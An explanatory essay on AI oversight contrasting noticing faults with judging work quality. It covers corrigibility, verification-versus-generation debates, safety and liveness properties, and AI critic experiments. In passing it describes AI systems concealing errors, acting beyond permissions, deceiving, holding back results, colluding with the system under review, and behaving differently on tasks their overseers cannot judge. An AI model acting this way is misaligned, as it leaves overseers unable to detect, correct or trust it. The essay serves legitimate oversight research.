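# Noticing that an AI has gone wrong versus judging the quality of its work

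## Two questions an overseer can ask

Overseeing an AI system means keeping track of what it does and stepping in when it does something it should not. The overseer is the person or group who answers for the system's behaviour and has the power to intervene, such as the developer that trains a model or the company that puts it to work. An overseer can ask two different questions. The first is how good the system's work is, or which of two pieces of work is better. Answering that question is judging, which most of the technical literature calls evaluation. The second is whether something has gone wrong. Learning that it has is noticing, or detection, and does not require grading the work as a whole.

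Suppose a hospital has an AI draw up its staff rota. Four hundred nurses cover twelve wards around the clock, with different qualifications, booked leave and legal limits on their hours. The manager who used to draw up the rota by hand can check that the one for March breaks no written rule, but it is hard for her to judge how good it is. To say how far it falls short of the best possible rota, she would need some idea of what that rota looks like, and nobody has one. Noticing a serious failure is easier, since even a porter can tell whether a ward had no nurses last night.

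The difference matters because developers are building systems whose work people struggle to judge, and some plans for keeping those systems safe rely on people only to notice that an AI has gone wrong. If noticing is easier than judging for every kind of fault, these plans could keep working long after people can no longer tell good work from bad. If it is easier only for some faults, the plans protect only against those, so it is important to know which ones they are.

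### Why feedback training needs judges

A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developer shapes its behaviour with feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of picks the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer $x$ a score $r(x)$. The fit looks for scores that make the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B come out near

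$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean people would pick A half the time, and a two-point lead for A means they would pick it about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This procedure gets all its information about quality from the raters' picks. Careless mistakes do little harm because they fall in both directions and largely cancel out. The larger problem arises when raters cannot judge the work. A rater who cannot tell which of two rotas is better may choose at random, in which case the reward model learns nothing from the pair. Or the rater may go by something visible, such as a neat layout or a confident covering note, and the reward model then learns to score those features highly. Collecting more picks from similar raters does not fix this, because they share the same bias. For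 some tasks a developer can replace the rater with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, but somebody has to be able to write the check.

One response is to develop methods that help people supervise systems whose work they could not assess unaided, which researchers call scalable oversight. Another is to build systems that need less judging, a property usually called corrigibility.

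### Corrigibility, and who does the noticing

A corrigible AI is disposed to keep its overseers informed and to accept their corrections. In *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) wrote that he wanted to build AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct any mistakes, and "remain informed about the AI's behavior and avoid unpleasant surprises". They should also help him make better decisions and stay in effective control of his resources, and they should ensure that later systems continue to do all this. Christiano calls an AI with these properties corrigible, which is a broader use of the term than that of earlier writers, who often meant one narrow behaviour, such as respecting an off switch. He credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles.

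Christiano thinks this disposition is fairly easy for a machine to learn. A system can predict that its overseer wants it to stop when she presses the off button, or that she does not want it to lie to her, without a detailed picture of human values. He argues that, given a description of a proposed course of action, "is agent X being misled?" is a relatively easy question, at least compared with devising the deception. This claim is about what an AI can predict of its overseer's reaction. It applies to the overseer herself only if she gets an honest description of the plan, and a system that is misleading her is unlikely to give her one. Christiano also says that the argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, and he relies on other methods to make the system reliable elsewhere.

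Seven years later, Max Harms (2024) went further in *0. CAST*. Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though he presents the proposal as his own. He sees corrigibility as one simple property that gives rise to obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and a willingness to accept shutdown and modification. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", meaning that developers should train for that property and give the system no other top-level goal. Christiano expects corrigibility to come along with a system that tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, but Harms doubts it. A system with a slightly wrong notion of what people want, such as one that overrates happiness, has a reason to keep quiet about the error, because people would remove the error if they learned of it. By his own later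 account, Harms's attempt at a mathematical measure of corrigibility failed "catastrophically", so the working definition is still verbal.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe a corrigible model as one that volunteers its reasoning, uncertainties and potential flaws in a form people can follow. It asks for advice before making ambiguous or irreversible decisions, and it accepts shutdown or a change of goals without resistance or manipulation. They contrast this with current feedback training, which in their view optimises for looking aligned without changing the model's deeper motives. The proposal still rests on argument. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it in practice.

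Under both accounts, people have much less of the AI's work to judge, but they still have to notice when the AI has gone wrong. An off switch does nothing until someone sees a reason to press it. Christiano and Harms each expect a nearly corrigible system to help people make it more corrigible, though *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) disputes this. In Harms's version, the developers still make the changes. They move the system step by step into unfamiliar tasks, look for the smallest examples of incorrigible behaviour, and add each one they find to the training data, so any example they miss is left out. He thinks the strategy is most likely to fail because the developers see good behaviour in the laboratory, mistake it for real corrigibility, and release the system too early. He also worries that an operator might receive a correct warning from a corrigible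 AI, misunderstand it and go ahead.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, made a related suggestion in 2025 about automated safety research. He was concerned that AI systems might do this research much faster than people can assess it, so that human review would delay the work. He suggested that the research could continue while people read the results as they appear and step in only when they identify a problem. He added in a footnote that they must identify it before it is too late. This arrangement relies on people noticing problems, but Carlsmith does not treat it as a substitute for judging research well, which takes up most of his essay.

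### What noticing saves and what it costs

The most obvious reason noticing is easier than judging is that it needs only a threshold, while judging often needs a ranking. A hospital that trains a rota planner with comparisons has to say which of two decent rotas is better, and the differences get finer as the planner improves. To notice a failure, the hospital only has to recognise a rota that falls below an acceptable standard. That standard can stay at a level people can assess clearly, however good the best rotas become.

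A fault may also have a witness, meaning a specific piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm it. For a program that might be an input that makes it crash. For the rota it is the entry that shows nobody on Ward 7 on Tuesday night. One witness settles the matter, and whoever finds it can ignore the other wards. Calling the rota good means looking at all of them, and at requirements that nobody wrote down. (Complexity theory has an exact relative of this asymmetry in the gap between generation, producing a solution, and verification, checking a given one.)

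An overseer who only has to notice trouble can also wait for results, which leaves less to assess. A manager who approves the March rota on 20 February has to forecast how it will work. Someone looking only for trouble can wait until April, when there are records of who turned up, which wards called for help and what the agency staff cost.

Many people can also watch for faults at once, including people who could not grade a rota. If each of 100 nurses has a 2% chance of spotting a particular fault, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The true figure is somewhat lower because colleagues tend to overlook the same things. If the fault leaves nothing for a nurse to see, adding more nurses doesn't help. A nurse who does see it also has to reach somebody who can change the rota.

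Noticing takes less work in these ways, but it has two requirements that judging mostly avoids. First, it has to cover everything the system does. Judging can rely on samples, because people can rate a few thousand answers and training extends the lesson to millions of others. But if inspectors look at a random one in a hundred actions and the system takes a single disastrous action, they have only a 1% chance of looking at it, however skilled they are. Second, noticing has to cover actions in real use, where conditions may differ from those of any test, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

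A rating used for training is as useful next week as it is today, but a fault has to be noticed in time. The detection lag is the time between a fault occurring and the responsible people learning of it. That lag plus the time they need to respond must be shorter than the time until the damage can't be repaired. Potham and Harms try to avoid this time limit by having the system ask before it does anything irreversible. But the person asked must then decide whether the plan is sound before there are any outcomes or complaints to examine, so the gravest decisions still depend on her ability to judge the system's work.

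### Faults of conduct and faults of quality

So far "something has gone wrong" has covered two kinds of fault. A conduct fault is a wrong in how the system acted, whatever the quality of the result. If the hospital's AI has no permission to change leave records and deletes a nurse's booked week to close a gap, that is a conduct fault even if the rota is good. Falsely telling the manager that it honoured all leave would be another. A quality fault is a defect in the work itself, such as a wrong conclusion or a hidden bug, and can occur even when the system has acted properly.

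The argument that noticing is easier than judging is strongest when the problem is the AI's conduct. To establish that the AI deleted the leave, the manager needs the access log and the list of permissions, but she doesn't need to know what makes a rota good. Christiano's examples of easy predictions are that the overseer wants the off button to work and does not want a machine to lie to her. Both are about conduct, as is nearly everything on Harms's list. Neither Christiano nor Harms shows that people would find a subtle error in a long piece of expert work easier to spot than to assess.

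Corrigibility helps with some quality faults, because a corrigible system reports the flaws it suspects, but it cannot report flaws it is unaware of. An honest planner that has misunderstood how tiring a certain shift pattern is will answer every question truthfully, accept every correction, and keep planning tiring shifts. People may even be less inclined to check its work because it behaves well. The fault is then silent, meaning that it produces no sign its overseers would recognise in the period that matters. Faults of conduct can also be silent when a system hides what it has done, but a quality fault can be silent even when nobody is hiding anything.

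### Three bad rotas

Suppose that in its first month the hospital's AI leaves Ward 7 without a nurse on a Tuesday night. The evening shift has nobody to hand over to, and within an hour or two the manager knows and phones for a replacement. This mistake takes little effort to notice because the rota is clearly unacceptable, a single entry proves it, the manager finds out without having to check, and any of a dozen people could raise the alarm.

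Now suppose that the AI fills every shift and obeys every rule, but does so by repeatedly giving the same people a late shift followed by an early one, and by giving them single, scattered days off. No single week looks bad, but over two years sick leave climbs and thirty experienced nurses resign. The hospital counts the resignations but may never notice that the rota contributed to them. The same two years brought a pay dispute, a hard flu season and a new director, and no ward worked to a different rota that could serve as a comparison. Complaints of exhaustion don't single out the rota either, because nurses everywhere make them. The harm is visible and far above any sensible threshold, but the fault behind it is silent because nothing connects the harm to the AI. The AI's conduct might contain evidence if it foresaw the exhaustion and kept quiet, but there is none to find if it did not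 foresee it.

The last rota is 5% worse than the best possible one. If a perfect plan would cost £4 million a year in overtime and agency staff, this one costs £4.2 million. Nobody will ever notice, because the only convincing evidence would be the better rota, and finding that is the job the hospital gave to the AI. An overseer who relies on noticing has in effect accepted this loss, since noticing only catches work that falls below some threshold. That seems acceptable for a rota. It may be less acceptable when the work is a safety test of another AI and the missing 5% is a danger the test should have caught.

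The manager's incident log would not show her how many faults she is missing, because it contains only the ones people noticed and so omits the exhausting rota. A log of forty rota faults in a year, each caught by staff within a day, could look like excellent oversight even if staff had missed many others. The detection rate is the share of real faults that people notice, so to learn it somebody has to know about the faults independently, for instance by planting them or by going back over old work with better tools.

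The evidence therefore has to show what share of serious faults people notice, and how soon, in work whose quality they could not have judged. It also has to show whether that share falls once developers train and select systems for work in which nobody has noticed anything wrong.

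## What theory says about finding faults and ruling them out

Some limits on what an overseer can notice follow from logic alone. People who discuss AI oversight usually approach these limits through the saying "verification is easier than generation", which means that checking a solution takes less work than producing one. The saying comes from a conjecture about one class of problems, and much of the work people want from AI lies outside that class. If it were true of all work, people could hand tasks to systems far more capable than themselves and check the results.

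### Where the saying comes from

Suppose the hospital's rota has to obey a long list of written rules. A computer can check a finished rota against each rule in turn, and doubling the size of the hospital makes the check only a few times longer. Finding a rota that obeys all the rules can be far harder. Even 100 yes-or-no choices give $2^{100}$ combinations, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Good planning software avoids most of that search on real rotas, but nobody has found a method that stays fast for every possible set of rules.

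Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. They call this polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Formally, a question belongs to NP if there is a fast checker $V$ such that, for every input $x$,

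$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a short } w \text{ with } V(x, w) = 1$$

For the rota, $x$ is the list of staff and rules, and the certificate $w$ is a rota that obeys them.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can answer the question unaided needs no certificate. Whether the reverse is true is a famous open problem. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes it as whether a computer can solve in polynomial time whatever it can verify in polynomial time, and warns that this is subtler than it sounds. Most computer scientists expect that it can't, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some questions have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

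### A task that is easier to do than to check

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this conjecture supports much less than people take from it. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that where verification is easy, it is easier than generation.

He then gave an opposite example, a task that is harder to check than to do. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes, is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

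Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Suppose a program H could read the text of any program and correctly report whether that program would halt when run on its own text. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on whatever text it receives, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it halts if H outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if H outputs "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

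Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program will halt, but some programs are still easy to check. For example, a program without loops or recursion will halt. Several replies under Wentworth's post build on this distinction between checking all programs and checking particular ones.

Paul Christiano, whose account of corrigibility the previous section described, replied that people who delegate work can reject anything that isn't clearly correct. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He would need very precise instruments to check a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, but he can just ask for a taller one. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can ask the programmer to try again.

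This rule works when the overseer can tell that work is unclear. Wentworth answered that someone trying to deceive her will search for work that fools both her and her check, and she will not send back work she feels sure about. Two years later, Wentworth (2024) returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, with examples from household goods. A commenter there wrote that hard-to-check work is fairly harmless when the reviewer knows she is unsure but dangerous when she is confident and has overlooked something, and expected the dangerous case to be rare with a good reviewer. That may be true when the work comes from an ordinary colleague, but it is in doubt when the work comes from a system more capable than the reviewer.

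Another reply was that the overseer should demand a proof along with the solution. Turing's theorem does not stop a programmer from attaching a proof that her own program halts, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. If the proof is too long or obscure, the overseer sends back both the program and the proof. This makes checking easy but makes the author's job harder, because she must produce something provable. That is a reasonable demand for a sorting routine, but nobody knows what a proof would look like for a hospital's five-year staffing strategy.

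Wentworth also thought that checking looks easier than it is because people don't have to catch every error in everyday life. If missing an error in a paper were punishable by death, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That may be enough when frauds are small and frequent, because the overseer will catch some of them and can then stop using the system. But it gives little protection if the first fraud she misses does irreparable damage.

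### Letting someone else point to the flaw

Christiano conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of code has a security problem. He put this down to the position of the two sides: an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a correct claim that the code has a security problem is quite easy to confirm. A second AI can do the searching, and the human only has to check what it reports. (Experiments with AI critics and debates test this idea.)

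He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a weakness that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out. He had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they knew where it was. Wentworth replied that the lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to recognise one. He pointed to juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's case and are still, in his view, wildly unreliable.

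Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange where software is concerned. Someone who finds a weakness can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody can follow their reasoning. He also suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, which would show how the difficulty grows without requiring a flaw that nobody can ever see. A jury can't rely on such a demonstration. Many claims about research or strategy are more like the jury's case, because the only decisive test is to carry out the plan.

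Another commenter raised a different objection. Suppose the AI reports a problem, the developers fix it, and they ask again. Each round confirms that there was a problem but not that none remain, which is what the developers want to know.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence, and the amount depends on how good the search is. Suppose the chance that the code has a hole is $h$, the critic finds a real hole with probability $d$, and it never raises a false alarm. When the critic finds nothing, the chance that a hole remains is

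$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}$$

If $h$ is 50% and $d$ is 90%, the chance falls to about 9%. If $d$ is 50%, it falls only to 33%. If the critic shares the author's blind spot, or is colluding with the author, $d$ may be close to zero, and then finding nothing barely lowers the chance. The developers therefore need to measure the critic's detection rate independently.

### One witness or every input

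The disagreement over security holes comes down to a difference between two statements. "There is a fault" is true if at least one input makes the program misbehave, and that input is a witness. "There is no fault" is a claim about every input:

$$\text{fault: } \exists x \; \text{Bad}(x) \qquad\qquad \text{no fault: } \forall x \; \text{not Bad}(x)$$

If the inputs are short and a computer can quickly check whether a given input is bad, the question of whether a program has a fault is in NP. The question of whether it has no faults is in co-NP, because a single bad input is a short proof that the answer is no, while a yes may have no short proof. Most computer scientists believe that NP and co-NP differ. If so, some programs without faults have no short proof that they are free of them, and even an honest and brilliant assistant could not supply one.

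The rota that was 5% worse than the best possible one fits this pattern. A critic who wants to show that it is wasteful only has to establish that a cheaper legal rota exists, and the cheaper rota is a certificate for that. A manager who wants to call her rota the best has to establish that no cheaper legal rota exists, which is a claim about all possible rotas.

But the critic still has to find the cheaper rota. Finding a witness like this is generation, which can be as hard as the original task, and only confirming the fault is verification. So even if verification is easier than generation, as the saying goes, this means only that others can readily be convinced once someone has noticed a fault and found a witness. Noticing the fault in the first place may still be hard.

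Testing is a search for witnesses, and it can cover only a small part of a large input space. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying each one, and that tests do rule out bugs on the inputs they cover. Trying every input is practical only when there are few of them, and the multiplier has too many.

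Dijkstra also observed that the circuit would perform a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its whole working life. It had to be right on all of them only because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. An overseer who waits for faults to appear in use avoids much of this burden because she deals only with the inputs that arise, but she learns of each fault by bearing its consequences.

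Dijkstra's own remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box. A proof by mathematical induction can cover infinitely many inputs in half a page. The theory therefore allows people to rule out faults in particular systems, if those systems are built so that a proof is possible. A large program is likely to be correct only if its parts are very reliable. Dijkstra estimated that if each of $N$ components is correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with probability of about $p^N$. For 1,000 components, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, that is about 37%.

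### Two primes and their product

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a cleaner example than halting. Someone multiplies two prime numbers and hands over the product, claiming it has exactly two prime factors. The claim can be very hard to check, even though the number is easy to make.

The product of the primes 1,009 and 1,013 is 1,022,117. A person who is given the factors and the product can confirm that they match with one multiplication. She can confirm that both factors are prime by dividing each by the 11 primes up to 31, which takes 22 small divisions. If she is given only the product, she can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but the first 168 primes all fail before she reaches 1,009. With numbers this small, the search is only tedious. If the primes have 300 digits each, an ordinary computer can still check the factors quickly, because there are fast tests for primes, but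 nobody knows a practical way for it to find them from the product alone.

Suppose the maker cheats and makes the same claim about 1,113,121, which is $101 \times 103 \times 107$. Those three factors are a witness against the claim, and anyone can confirm them by multiplying. But somebody has to find them first, and if the factors are hundreds of digits long, the false claim could go undetected indefinitely.

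In this example the true claim has a short certificate, as does the false one, even though checking without help would mean considering a huge number of possible divisors. An overseer who refuses any number that arrives without its factors cannot be fooled, however clever the maker is. She can insist on the factors because the maker must have had them when it made the number. Someone who writes a large program usually has no comparable proof that it is secure, and an AI that proposes a research direction may have only a plausible-sounding argument to offer. Demanding certificates works well for tasks where producing good work also produces the evidence that it is good.

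### Bad events and promised good ones

So far we have considered faults in a finished piece of work. We can also ask whether a fault must eventually show in the growing record of an AI that acts over months.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished two types of requirement on a running program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to how dangerous the event would be. "No ward is ever without a nurse" is a safety property of the hospital's AI, and "Every nurse who asks to change wards eventually gets a move" is a liveness property.

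Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and a requirement $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of the run. $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta: \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

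Here $\beta$ is any way the run might continue. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ can still turn out well:

$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta: \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

A breach of a safety property therefore always shows in a finite record, but a breach of a liveness property never does. Even if a nurse asked for a move two years ago and is still waiting, the AI might arrange it tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property, so a finite record will show breaches of only the safety part.

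This sets a limit on runtime monitoring, in which a program reads the record as it grows and raises an alarm when the record breaks a rule. A monitor can check each change to the leave records against the AI's permissions and raise an alarm at the first forbidden change. If it receives the request before the change takes effect, it can block the change. But no monitor can establish from the record so far that a promised move will never come.

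In a later account of his paper, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Acting without permission is therefore a breach of safety, which gives a firmer basis to the idea that faults of conduct are easier to notice than faults of quality. However, the theorem assumes a complete record, and a real log contains only what somebody set it up to record. If the AI can change staff leave records without creating a log entry, a monitor that reads the log will miss the change.

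Overseers can often make violations of a liveness property noticeable by adding a deadline. "Every nurse gets a move within 90 days" is a safety property, because the record would show a breach on day 91. But the deadline has to be reasonable, and for open-ended work nobody may know what a reasonable deadline is. If a hospital asks an AI to find a treatment for a rare disease and has no result by a five-year deadline, it knows that the result is late, but not whether the problem is hard, the AI is incompetent or the AI is holding back.

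A monitor misses the exhausting rota for another reason. Alpern and Schneider's definitions apply to requirements that a single run either meets or breaks. "The rota drives nobody to resign" is not such a requirement, because it involves comparing the rota with a different one.

### What nobody can write down

All of these results start from a precisely stated requirement. Alpern and Schneider acknowledged that "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts, so nobody can prove that a formal definition of them is the right one. The gap between the formal requirement and what people actually want is small for a multiplication circuit, since everyone agrees on what the product should be, but much larger for the work people would most like to delegate.

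In the discussion under his 2024 essay, Wentworth gave the example of buying the fridge that best fits his long-term values. He cannot write a formula that is true exactly when a given fridge is the best one, because neither what he says he values nor what his purchases reveal is the same as his long-term values. He could check every step of an AI's mathematical proof that a fridge is the best and still couldn't tell whether the proof started from the right assumptions about what he wants. So asking for a proof does not help him choose a fridge, although it solved the problem with the halting program.

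Another commenter replied that this is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory. A mathematician can describe a procedure that would solve a hard counting problem after an enormous amount of computing, but nobody can describe such a procedure for choosing the fridge. If someone could write down a quick formula that gave every fridge its correct score, the buyer could easily compute all the scores and take the highest. The buyer lacks that formula, and more computing power would not supply it.

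The reply is correct, and it weakens arguments on both sides. These results apply only once people have said exactly what they want, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that people can check an AI's strategic advice, and Turing's theorem does not show that they can't.

Noticing faults has an advantage over judging quality because it can start from a partial definition. A buyer who cannot define the best fridge can still require that it keep milk below five degrees, and the hospital can forbid wards without staff even if it has no formula for a good rota. But such a list covers only the faults somebody thought of. Once the hospital has worked out that late shifts followed by early ones exhaust people, it can add a rule against them, and software will find every breach before the rota goes out. Discovering that the pattern does harm is the difficult part, and software can't search for breaches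 until the rule exists.

Even when people know what they want, writing it down can take as much work as doing the task. Wentworth gave the example of tools that prove a program meets a formal specification. He thought that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the program, and that security experts would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

One critic in the same discussion complained that Wentworth had argued that verification is not *easy*, when the claim was only that it is *easier* than generation. Both can be true. If a piece of research would take people 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but an overseer with a week to spare still can't do it. Wentworth replied that for AI risk a single property can be enough to block delegation, if people's survival depends on it and they cannot check for it. His examples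 were whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it is building another AI. His critics answered that deception takes many forms and people can check for some of them. Developers who found the easier forms would learn that their training produces deceptive systems, and could then change the training or stop. But they would get this warning only if a tendency to deceive showed up in clumsy ways before it led to serious, subtle deception.

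### When checking is easy

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, listed five conditions that make a task easy to verify in a way that helps train an AI:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
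- the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. This is a generalisation from experience, not a proven result. His main evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks people proposed. As he notes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

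An overseer who only wants to notice faults doesn't need the ranking, and she may not need the speed either if the system acts rarely. She does need agreement about what counts as a fault, and a check whose result tracks real failures. The hospital's written rules meet both conditions, but exhaustion among nurses meets neither very well.

Wei thinks that checking an answer is sometimes as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. He adds that work done in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark. A thorough set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check, though the person who writes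 the tests still has to know which failures to look for.

One of his examples of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build. He writes that any layperson can quickly see that it is working properly. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether a stranger could read the messages.

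## How well people judge work they could not have produced

Whether noticing a fault is easier than judging the work depends partly on how well people judge. Since 2022, researchers have measured this in experiments where an AI helps the judge. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), written when he worked at OpenAI, sets out the reasoning behind many of these experiments. He argued that if a language model writes a whole code base, people will miss many of its bugs, as they do in code that people write. But if a second model points to a line and names an input on which it fails, a programmer can check that claim much more easily than she could have found the bug. Christiano had made the same point to Wentworth about security holes. Leike thinks the principle holds in most fields, including academic research and research on AI safety, with exceptions such as cryptography.

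He sorted tasks into levels. People can judge a level-one task unaided, and a level-two task with help from an assistant whose work they can judge unaided. Writing a large program is a level-two task if people can confirm each bug the assistant reports. Sometimes the only proof of a bug is a complicated test that may itself contain mistakes. People then need another assistant to check the test, and writing the program becomes a level-three task.

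Leike thought level two would already give people safety research free of any flaw they could confirm once somebody pointed it out. Flaws would remain if the assistant missed them or if people couldn't recognise them even when shown. He also thought it would be hard to know when to trust the assistant, because nobody can assess its work directly at the higher levels. A model might learn to recognise tasks beyond its overseers' ability to judge and behave differently from how they intend on those tasks.

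### A critic lists the flaws

In the simplest form of this help, a model answers a question, a critic lists specific flaws in the answer, and a person checks each one. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's full path began with that text. The critic objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer who might have missed this flaw even after several readings can confirm it in a minute by trying a file in "/safedir-old", whose path begins with "/safedir" but is outside the permitted folder.

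In an early trial at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to find flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One summary of a story set in the video game Minecraft placed it in a medieval kingdom and didn't mention the game. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Most of the flaws the helped group reported came directly from the model, so part of the increase could reflect a willingness to accept minor complaints. But that willingness would not explain why the helped group also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

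Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to tell whether an answer has a flaw with its ability to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better at criticising their own answers. The models' ability to explain flaws showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to detect them, and the researchers concluded that large models still have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques. An overseer could use a score that marks an answer as probably flawed to decide where to look harder, but without an explanation, she would have to find the flaw herself to confirm it.

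Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human feedback to train CriticGPT, a critic for code. So that they would know of specific bugs in the code, they paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could consult a critic and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

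Other contractors then reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT asked for a critique both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues blamed the contractors' short reviews first, then gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were typical of the people OpenAI used to train them.

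The critic also reviewed training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When it flagged a problem, a person re-examined the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the critic selected the answers that people re-examined, and people may rate more harshly after reading a critique. Still, the difference suggests that raters had missed many faults they could recognise once these were pointed out.

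### False alarms and silence

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from the critic's list often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without the critic. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, reports that other reviewers preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar trade-off in reviews of scientific papers, where AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer but were correct less often.

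False alarms matter more when faults are rare, and serious faults usually are. Suppose one piece of work in 100 has a serious fault, and the critic catches 90% of these faults but also flags 10% of the sound work. Out of 10,000 pieces, it flags 90 faulty ones and 990 sound ones, so only one alarm in twelve is real. The overseer has to check all 1,080 and may stop looking closely after a long run of false alarms.

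She can also get a check wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore separates how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If she tests the file function with a folder called "/other", she makes the second kind of error, because the function correctly rejects that folder and she learns nothing about the bug.

A critic's failure to find a flaw tells an overseer little unless the overseer knows how often the critic catches flaws. Leike proposed measuring that rate with a randomised trial. Researchers take real requests and answers, add a flaw to some of the answers, and show each reviewer either the original or the flawed version. Some reviewers get an AI assistant and others work alone, and the researchers count how many find the added flaw.

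Someone in Leike's audience objected that reviewers might detect the edit rather than the flaw, for instance because the edited passage has a different style. Leike agreed that this could be a problem and added that if an AI had planted the flaws, an AI assistant might recognise them as something an AI would plant.

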